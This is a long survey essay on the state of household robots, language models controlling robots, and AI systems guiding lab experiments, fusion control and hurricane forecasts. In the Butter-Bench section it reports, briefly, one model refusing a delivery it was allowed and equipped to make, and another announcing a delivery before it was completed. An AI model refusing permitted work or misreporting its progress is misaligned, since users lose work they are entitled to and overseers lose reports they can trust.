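| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Unfamiliar kinds of clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Removing and closing the bag |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves |
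| Cook simple meals | Early research | No complete pasta dish or salad |

A robot from the American company Figure has moved glasses, bowls and plates between sink, dishwasher and cabinets, added detergent and started the machine. It didn't handle forks or knives, and Figure hadn't shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Rivière and Denain also note that nobody had tested robots on a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food.

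They consider this kind of transfer to new objects and places the main obstacle, ahead of speed. A robot that takes five times as long as a person to fold laundry is still useful if the owner is out. Robots can already do a single task reliably. A DYNA Robotics machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. However, napkins vary much less than the contents of a laundry basket.

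The "Robot Olympics" tests a wider range of skills. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of everyday tasks that seemed beyond current robots, such as washing a greasy pan, using a key and turning a sock inside out. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that, on average, its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of each task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new demonstrations.

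Because an outsider chose the tasks, the company couldn't pick ones that suited its robots. It also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same demonstrations, without any of the earlier robot data. That model never succeeded and completed only 9% of the average task. Training on images and text evidently doesn't help much without a lot of data from robots moving things. But the 52% success rate is an early result from a project that made no special effort to make the robots reliable, and a household would want a higher rate.

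*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) gives a much worse figure, taken from Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The survey describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. The 88% failure rate comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of long household activities, where the best system fully completed 12.4% of tasks. On RLBench, a benchmark of shorter tasks for a robot arm at a table, the corresponding success rate is 89.4%.

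Both benchmarks are simulations, so the headline figure doesn't measure how often physical robots fail in people's homes. Task length may explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks. A robot with an 89.4% chance of getting each step right would complete a 19-step chore about 12% of the time. BEHAVIOR-1K also requires robots to move around the house, so length is probably not the only reason.

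### Robots at work, with people standing by

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published results from a San Francisco laundromat where robots from the startup Weave fold customers' clothes. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) puts the share of autonomous work at 92% and attributes the figure to Levine. The company's own account (Physical Intelligence, 2026) measures autonomy as a percentage of total time, and says remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong.

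So 92% means that a person was in control for about five minutes of every hour, not that the robot folded 92 out of 100 garments correctly by itself. If the interruptions were evenly spread, one person could look after 12 robots. That might make a good business for a laundromat, but a family would have to accept a stranger looking through the robot's cameras several times during a load of washing.

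Including Weave's own recordings in the model's general training halved interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. This supports Levine's plan to let robots improve on the job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets other companies upload their own data and adapt the latest models to their robots. Many users evidently still need to train models for their own tasks, despite what π0.7 can do without such training.

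The best evidence from ordinary homes came from Figure in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. They completed 56% of the trials, with no credit for partly finished tasks. Figure chose the chores and ran the test itself, but it used ten times as many homes as the π0.5 test and scored the results more strictly.

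A version of the model that trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior completed only 9%. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, and that this result came one month in. Figure's comparison shows what the recordings add but doesn't test them alone, so it fits Levine's view of such recordings as a supplement to robot data.

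Buyers can also order NEO, a humanoid for the home made by 1X, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang was until recently 1X's vice president of AI. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that the first ones should reach American homes by the end of 2026, and that operators would steer them at first because they couldn't yet work fully by themselves. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

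An operator who steers NEO from another city to empty a customer's dishwasher is doing useful work, and the recordings could serve as demonstrations for later models. But the task is then evidence of what a person can do with NEO's body. Sales figures will be weak evidence of what the robot can do on its own unless they are published with the number of hours operators spend steering it.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

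Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, doubts that training on videos will give humanoids skilled hands. In a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and that a person with numb fingertips takes several times as long to light a match. A video of someone handling a glass records none of what the fingers feel. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had plenty of the right data in a suitable form, but they have no comparable collection for touch.

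Holson's tasks were a good test of this because he had chosen several that he thought required touch or many-fingered hands. In a comment reproduced in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he says he was "wrong on all those counts", because Physical Intelligence managed with cameras and simple pincers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but more demonstrations were apparently enough.

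Cameras can pick up some of what fingers would feel, because peanut butter visibly spreads and a sponge visibly flattens under pressure. The robot also receives its joint positions, and an arm that stops short of its target has probably met resistance. A film of water on a transparent glass gives far fewer clues, and by the time a camera shows the glass slipping, it may be too late to stop it.

Holson's concession therefore answers the claim that robots can't do such tasks at all without touch, but it leaves open whether they can do them as quickly and reliably as people. Rivière and Denain estimate that the key-turning robot was about five times slower than a person, and the average success rate across the whole set was 52%. Much of this shortfall could have causes other than the lack of touch, such as too few demonstrations. Running the same tasks with and without touch sensors, using equal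 amounts of training data, would help show how much touch matters.

Manufacturers are adding touch anyway. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands for NEO that can sense contact, control their force and withstand water, but says the robot still can't reliably do everyday chores on its own. Better hands remove only part of Brooks's objection, because a network still has to learn what the touch signals mean. It can't learn that from film of people doing chores, but it could learn it from the robot's own practice, since every attempt with such a hand records touch along with the images.

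### How much of this comes from self-play

None of the household robots described here learned by playing against itself. They had no opponent, and nearly everything they could do when they started practising came from people or the web. Ace, the table tennis robot that practised from scratch in a simulator, learned more like AlphaGo Zero than they did.

| | AlphaGo Zero | π∗0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random moves | Web data and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations |
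| Source of better actions | Tree search | Human corrections and the robot's own best attempts |
| Score | Rules of Go | Human judgment and time taken |
| Practice | 4.9 million games in three days | Hundreds of attempts per round |

The two systems share a method that is older and more general than self-play. Both learn to predict how well things will turn out, use the prediction to judge individual actions, and train the policy to prefer the better ones. This kind of practice doubled the robots' output on the hardest of Physical Intelligence's tasks. But the robots had to learn from demonstrations and web data before practice could help. The model without earlier robot training failed every task in the Robot Olympics.

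Household robots are taught more like the original AlphaGo than like AlphaGo Zero. They imitate people first and then practise, as the original AlphaGo did, but people still judge the robots' attempts.

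## Language models put in charge of robots

Household robots learn mostly from demonstrations, but engineers can also connect a robot to a general-purpose language model and see how well the model runs it. This directly tests whether skill learned without a body helps to control one. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists the reasons researchers doubted this would work: language models respond too slowly and are poor at spatial and causal reasoning. Isola thinks the newest models are starting to overcome these limits. If so, a software update alone could make any robot with an internet connection more capable.

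A language model can do several jobs for a robot. It can choose the steps of a task and leave the movements to other software. It can write the program that controls the robot, or the reward function used to train it. It can also control the movements directly. A model can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another.

### Choosing the steps

SayCan, a Google system from April 2022, used a language model to pick each step from a list of skills the robot already had. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) gives the example of a spill. The model could work out that the robot should get a rag and go to the spill, and that a placemat would make a poor rag.

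A sensible step may still be impossible at the moment, so SayCan multiplied two numbers for each skill:

score = (chance that the step is useful) × (chance that it succeeds from here)

SayCan scored each skill by multiplying two numbers. A language model rated how useful the skill would be, and a value network trained on the robot's skills estimated its chance of success. Suppose "pick up the sponge" gets 0.5 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, because no sponge is within reach. Its score is 0.05. If "go to the counter" gets 0.3 and 0.9, it scores 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter. In a mock kitchen, SayCan was given 101 instructions. It chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of the 101 and carried out 74% of the 101 successfully.

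Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, tested little besides a language model's choice of steps. Their company, Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, so moving it took little skill. On each turn the model saw photographs and a map, and chose an action such as driving to a point or messaging someone. The overall job was to deliver butter to a person in the building. Six models each made five attempts at every task. Three people steered the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the building or the tasks beforehand.

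| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where to | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 0% | 100% |
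| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models, but none of them detected that the user had moved. Grok 4 announced a delivery and went back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. When planning routes, the models kept choosing points in a straight line to the target, regardless of walls. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded at route planning in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed that to luck, because the robot had drifted around the corner after repeated failures.

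Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 specially to reason about physical situations. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training didn't help, but the evidence is thin. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 in 8, a difference that chance could easily produce. Google also hasn't said which version of Gemini it started from, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's speed suggests it was a smaller one than 2.5 Pro.

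In a magazine article partly reproduced in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, Rodney Brooks says that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. Figure's choice of a fairly small language model to direct its humanoids partly supports this view. It suggests to Sharrock and colleagues that movement, not reasoning, still limits what such robots can do. But the best model of 2025 still failed 60% of the time on Butter-Bench, which made movement easy.

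Newer models are better at navigating. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, some from Anthropic and some from its competitors, control various robots, most of them simulated. In one set of tests, the model steered a robot dog through mazes and around obstacles while an already trained policy moved the legs. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40 at best, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.

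Models often lost track of where they were. Adding a compass reading as text raised every model's score, while most extra pictures made little difference. Mythos Preview could plan a whole route from a map in advance on an easy course after seeing one example, but it failed every time on a harder course, even after 20 practice runs. No model could guide a physical robot dog once around the office corridors. In one test, a trash can appeared to the left of a mark on the camera image, so Opus 4.6 judged it safe to keep walking. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of meters.

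Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The supervisor could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On the 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct did worse with every supervisor than it did alone, because the supervisors overrode good movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never managed alone, Mythos Preview completed a fair share. A general model may therefore help most on tasks that are unfamiliar to the specialized model, if it can identify those tasks.

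### Writing the code and the reward

In 2023, researchers from Nvidia and several universities introduced Eureka, an early success at writing rewards with a language model. It gave GPT-4 the simulator's code and a task description, and had it write several possible rewards as short programs. Each reward was used to train a policy in simulation, and GPT-4 read the results and wrote improved versions. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. In 2024, DrEureka extended the method to physical robots by also having the model choose the ranges of friction and other settings for domain randomization. With its help, a robot dog learned to walk on a yoga ball. People still had to supply the measure of success Eureka used to compare policies.

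*Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test in which Anthropic randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the maker's controller, then with its own program, and finally without any human steering. Only one team could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

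Claude helped most with getting a laptop to talk to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed wrong information online and gave up on the easiest method until the organizers gave them a hint. The team with Claude made mistakes too. It told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds, though the other team's table was less than five meters away, and an organizer had to grab the robot. With only two teams, differences between the people could explain part of the result. All eight participants used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have been slower than people who had never relied on it.

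Ten months later Anthropic repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the commands. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report these total times for the four tasks that both human teams had finished:

| | Time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
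| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Before the 2025 experiment, Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Opus 4.7 connected quickly, and much of its code worked on the first try. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team using Claude had written.

However, Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but didn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using the hand controller could bring it back after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it, so the robot was capable of the task. Claude also didn't have to work out how to move the legs, because the manufacturer's software did that.

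When Berman and colleagues did ask models to control a robot's legs, programs by several recent models kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. No model could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor. On simpler control problems, newer Claude models mostly started no better than older ones, but improved more after seeing their programs fail.

### Two agents that improve a robot's code

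*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RALLY, a method that also uses an opponent. Its two agents are called Alice and Bob, as in asymmetric self-play, but here both are language models and the policy is a program that people can read. Bob writes code to control a robot arm, and Alice reads the code and looks for weaknesses. For example, if the program locates objects only at the start, Alice can move one halfway through.

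Each round goes like this:

1. Bob's current program runs on the original scenes and on all of Alice's earlier ones.
2. Alice studies the code and the results, tries out some new scenes, and chooses one on which the program fails.
3. Bob revises the program.
4. The revision replaces the old program only if it does better on the new scene and no worse on any of the others.

Alice's score for a scene depends on Bob's success rate before the revision, s₀, and two rounds later, s_end:

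U = (1 − s₀) × max(0, s_end − s₀)

If Bob's success rate goes from 20% to 90%, Alice scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. She scores zero for a scene that is impossible or that Bob has already mastered, because he doesn't improve on either. Alice also has to keep the original goal, such as putting the can in the box, so she can't set Bob useless tasks like balancing a fork on a cup. The scores go into Alice's next prompt, and neither model is retrained.

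After eight rounds in simulation, Bob's average success on altered scenes that neither agent had seen rose by 14 to 20 percentage points, depending on which of four coding systems played Bob. In a smaller comparison, Alice raised success by 14.8 points when she could read the code and by 2.5 points when she saw only records of what the robot did. Random scenes gave no improvement.

In another version, Alice works as a teacher and sets related tasks that Bob can learn with small changes to the program. Yoo and colleagues then ran the finished programs on a physical arm, without further revision:

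| Task on the real arm | Bob alone | After rounds with Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a box | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with the can hidden from the main camera | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| The same, with the box moving partway through | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Four new combinations of object and container | 0 of 80 | 74 of 80 |

Bob's zero in the last row means little, because that program was written only for cans and boxes. The 74 successes are more informative, since the program had practised only in simulation. Still, the tasks were simple ones that involved picking something up and putting it down. The program also relied on ready-made tools for finding objects and moving the gripper, whose errors Alice and Bob couldn't correct.

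RALLY is encouraging evidence that training against opponents can help even in tasks that have no opponent. But it starts with models that have already learned to program from human code, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random moves.

### Issuing the movements

Until recently, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's movements directly. In tests that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, a model received camera images and directed how a simulated arm moved and turned its hand, one small motion at a time. On the LIBERO benchmark, success rates ranged from zero to 5.5% (11 of 200 attempts).

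OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was much better at this. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts with a real robot arm. It chose positions for the gripper, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. It fitted a round puzzle piece into a slot in only 2 of 20 attempts.

GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed two months later. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), average success rose from 19.6% with the older model to 41.2% with the new one. The new model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

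Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test in simulation. Language models controlled a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. Because the models could save and reuse code, the test involves programming as well as controlling movement.

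GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package.

The models did badly at housework. In the dishwasher task, they had to take one dish from a table and leave it in the rack, and across all the models this worked in only five of 90 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Robots trained on demonstrations have done both kinds of work, though mostly with practice on the particular task.

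Language models have nevertheless overtaken models built for robots in overall ratings. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot tests, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second. In one test with physical robots, the leading language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. These figures appear to include failed attempts, because Playground expects them to fall to about 3 minutes and $12 if the model completes nine in ten. If so, each attempt already costs roughly $12, which is expensive for a chore like putting something away.

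*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small experiment that tested GPT-6 Astra in different jobs. When Astra turned camera images into movements, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it instead chose among preset motions from a text description of the scene, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier task. The tests came from Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, and used a single robot setup. But they suggest that choosing steps isn't always the easier job, since a description can leave out details that the choice depends on.

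### Which failures are shrinking

Spatial judgement has improved most clearly. When Berman and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, older Claude models did better, which suggests they had trouble reading positions from pictures. But Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse without the images. Locating things precisely was still a major weakness in July. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could use a tool that gave the distance to a spot it pointed at in the image.

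Timing has improved much less. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 decisions a second, and the models in that study made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation while the models computed, but events in the physical world can't be paused. In September someone had GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's walking directly at 50 commands a second, and according to 机器之心 it lasted five seconds. Williams quotes Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, who finds Astra shocking but "currently" not very useful. Zeyu Shen of Princeton adds that it is too slow to react to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model on board for when its connection fails.

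Writing code in advance avoids much of this delay. Yoo and colleagues' arm followed a moving box in all 20 attempts because its finished program ran without calling the language model. This approach works only for changes the program can already handle.

Progress on contact is harder to judge. The knot and the T-shirt are real progress, and Playground finds that the leading system's relative strength at precision tasks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, after a year with no measurable gain. The dishwasher and washing machine tasks remain unsolved in simulation, where scores also depend on how well the simulator handles contact and cloth.

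### Experience borrowed from people

These models have no bodies, but they learned from text and photographs produced by people who do. Someone who had wiped up a spill, for example, wrote that a rag works better than a placemat. One can therefore object that the experiments show how much of other people's bodily experience a model can pick up from text and images, rather than what a mind can do without such experience.

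This objection is strong in the dispute about whether intelligence needs a body to arise. A language model's success can't show that bodies are unnecessary, because bodies helped to produce everything the model learned from. The objection is much weaker against the reply about physical effects, which requires only that the system doing the thinking has no body of its own. Opus 4.7 met that condition when it programmed the robot dog.

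But experience borrowed from humans has gaps, especially in touch, and their bodies may not resemble the robot's. In Butter-Bench, models drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake and refused to deliver butter because it had no arms, although, according to its instructions, it didn't need any.

Models can fill some gaps by practising. Familiar control problems appear often in training data, so Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game in which a program uses flippers to keep a ball in the air. All the models played badly when they moved the flippers directly, but over repeated attempts newer ones got much better at writing programs to play the game. They presumably used what they had read about gravity and bouncing balls, but they could not have read about this game, because it was new. They improved by acting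 and seeing the result, which is what supporters of the embodiment hypothesis say a mind needs, although the models controlled only simulated flippers.

A more damaging possibility is that the newest models have trained on robots. Playground finds that coding skill predicts skill with robots fairly well across 21 language models, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points above the prediction, which on Playground's scale means about nine times the expected odds of outscoring a rival. Playground believes that the companies are now training their models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't settle the question. Another plausible explanation is that GPT-6.2 Astra gained its spatial skill from work on a computer, since it also came first in a test of building interactive 3D scenes, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

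If the companies did use robot data, the autumn's best scores are partly evidence about learning with a body. This is less of a concern with the robot dog experiment, because Ilie and colleagues state that Claude's progress there didn't come from a concerted effort to improve its robotics. But in that experiment, other software controlled the legs, and the model never brought back the ball.

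## Designs, forecasts and instructions that others carry out

Language models still control robots slowly and unreliably, but an AI system's designs, forecasts and instructions can have physical effects when people or existing machines carry them out. By the end of 2026, AI systems had designed proteins that protect mice from snake toxins, controlled the shape of plasma inside a fusion reactor, chosen thousands of laboratory experiments and improved hurricane forecasts. None of these systems learned its task by self-play, and only the fusion controller was trained in a simulator.

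### Proteins that block snake toxins

Cobras and their relatives paralyse prey with small toxins that block the receptors through which nerves signal to muscles. Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025), in *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, designed proteins that stick to a toxin and cover the part that does the blocking:

1. RFdiffusion, a network from the University of Washington, started from randomly placed points and gradually turned them into a protein backbone that fitted the toxin.
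2. A second network chose a sequence of amino acids likely to fold into that backbone.
3. A third network predicted how each sequence would really fold, and the researchers discarded sequences whose prediction didn't match the design.
4. They ordered genes for the remaining designs, and bacteria made the proteins.
5. They measured how tightly each protein held the toxin, improved the best ones and tested them in mice.

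The mice survived doses of toxin that would otherwise have killed them. A real bite injects a mixture of many toxins, so this isn't yet a treatment.

Most designs fail when someone makes them. Watson and colleagues (2023), who introduced RFdiffusion, tested 95 designs against each of five target proteins, and 19% of the designs bound, although the success rate varies a lot between targets. Their previous method, based on physics calculations, had succeeded roughly a hundredth as often on the same targets. If each design has an independent 19% chance of binding, a laboratory needs to make 15 for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 0.19%, it needs almost 1,600. The laboratory work on each protein still takes as long as before, usually weeks, so the gain comes from making fewer proteins. *Think Twice* expected a better mind to save time on experiments in this way.

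RFdiffusion learned from known protein structures by removing noise that its training program had added to them, much as π0.5 learned to turn noise into arm movements. Lutz and colleagues (2023), also at the University of Washington, came closer to AlphaGo Zero by using a tree search to build up proteins piece by piece. Electron microscope images of the finished particles closely matched the designs. The search had no opponent, but it could try and undo pieces freely because the protein existed only in the computer during the search.

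Claims about new materials have been harder to judge. In 2023 an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Most of the targets were chosen from computer predictions. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many of the products appeared to be known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the predictions assumed. The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully, but the software had misidentified the products.

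### Holding a fusion plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold gas so hot that it has become a plasma. The plasma drifts and stretches, so the magnets must constantly correct it. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy to control the magnets on the TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy took in about 90 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

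The plasma-control policy was trained entirely in a simulator. An attempt ended with a penalty whenever the plasma entered conditions that the simulator modelled badly, so the policy learned to avoid those conditions. It then worked on the real machine without further training, producing several plasma shapes and briefly holding two separate plasmas at once.

Engineers could already control plasmas on the TCV with a set of separately designed controllers, so the main gain was less design work. To get a new plasma shape, they could describe it in the reward and train again. Experiments on the machine didn't get any faster. The TCV holds a plasma for only a few seconds and then needs about a quarter of an hour to cool. That allows about 32 attempts in an eight-hour day, which would have made learning by trial and error on the machine alone impractical.

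Like AlphaGo Zero, the method uses reinforcement learning, but it has no opponent. Its network is small and fast because making 10,000 decisions a second leaves no time for a tree search. The method succeeded for some of the same reasons as walking robots. Physicists have good equations for the magnetic fields, and the machine always has the same coils in the same places.

Tracey and colleagues (2023) later improved the accuracy of the plasma shapes by up to 65% in simulation, cut training time to a third or less, and confirmed the improvement in accuracy on the TCV. At the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in a model learned from past experiments, and used the policy to avoid an instability that can end a plasma. In 2025 DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction. The controller can't be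 tested on SPARC until people finish building the machine.

### GPT-5 and an automated laboratory

OpenAI accepts part of Kevin Kelly's objection to "thinkism". Its *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that progress in biology "runs through the lab", where experiments take time and money. OpenAI therefore connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

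In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments to make a protein more cheaply. They made it in mixtures containing lysate, the insides of broken-up bacteria, instead of in living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, a program checked that the laboratory could make them, and machines dispensed the liquids, kept them warm and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then read the results and proposed the next round. In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates.

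The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also yielded 27% more protein per liter.

GPT-5 deserves only part of the credit. At $422 a gram and 3.04 grams per liter, a liter of the new mixture costs about $1,283, which is $393 less than a liter of the old one. Roughly $330 of the saving comes from using less lysate and less of the DNA that encodes the protein. The laboratory's standard procedure fixed both amounts, though GPT-5 did find ingredients that kept the yield high with less lysate. Between the third and fourth rounds, staff also improved the lysate and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper containing the rival recipe. The results then jumped, and nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Smith and colleagues also took the rival recipe's yield from its published paper and didn't report running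 it alongside their own.

However, before it saw the paper, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in the rival recipe. It also noted that supposedly identical mixtures gave very different results. Staff changed some of the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell from over 40% to 17%.

People still wrote the machines' procedures, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the equipment. Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable supplies make up most of the cost of such experiments, so cheaper thinking would save little money on each one. A plate usually needs 20 hours to react, so six rounds need only five days of reaction time if all the plates in a round run together. Most of the six months must have gone on other things, such as waiting for machines and fixing the process, and some of that time could be cut.

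Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only two of GPT-5's plates. In one, a mistake in converting units left only two sugars in each mixture, and no protein formed. A more important limit was that when they used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six reached a high enough concentration to show up in a standard test.

This is trial and error with real results, but GPT-5 had no opponent and began with knowledge from human writing. It also needed tens of thousands of tests, which the laboratory made practical by running hundreds at once in tiny volumes. The case is therefore better evidence for combining AI with automation than for replacing experiments with careful thought.

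### A day's more warning of a hurricane

Google DeepMind's hurricane model was trained on records of past weather and storms. James Franklin, a former forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models have no knowledge of physics and find patterns in history too subtle for a person to extract. The version DeepMind launched in June 2025 produces 50 possible futures for a storm, up to 15 days ahead. The model doesn't use self-play, and a storm doesn't respond to the forecast as an opponent would.

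In the 2025 season, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths with smaller errors than the center's official forecasts, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through 6 September 2026 the model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and a method that combines several models did best. Google DeepMind (2026) estimates the overall gain at about a day, because its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

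Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center*, the WeatherNext model helped the center give exceptionally early warning, and Jamaican officials used the time to move supplies and organize evacuations. The head of Jamaica's meteorological service said such preparation saves lives. Nobody can measure how many lives it saved, because we don't know what people would have done with a worse forecast.

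A better storm forecast gives people more time to prepare and can spare towns outside the storm's path a needless evacuation. The wind is just as strong, though, and people still have to drive the buses and open the shelters.

An AI model can be good at one kind of forecast and poor at another. Local 10 reports that the European weather center's AI model was excellent at predicting storms' paths in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting their strength.

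### People working under AI guidance

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed workers to come before robot factories. Researchers have tested AI direction on a small scale in cooking, assembly, medicine and laboratory work.

In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people a headset through which an AI watched and advised them as they made tea, prepared two snacks or applied a tourniquet. *TanCRAFT* (2026) tested an assistant that warns people doing assembly work about a mistake before they make it. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) lent portable ultrasound scanners to 38 hospital doctors for two weeks, and half of the doctors also had software that showed how to move the probe. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*,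 Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners attempt laboratory work for eight weeks, some with access to language models and some without.

| Study | Measure | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellos and colleagues | Success on first attempt | 20% (29% with paper instructions) | 70% |
| *TanCRAFT* | Average number of mistakes | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| *TanCRAFT* | Success | 45% | 70% |
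| Kumar and colleagues | Median time for five views of the heart | 266 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the main three-task sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

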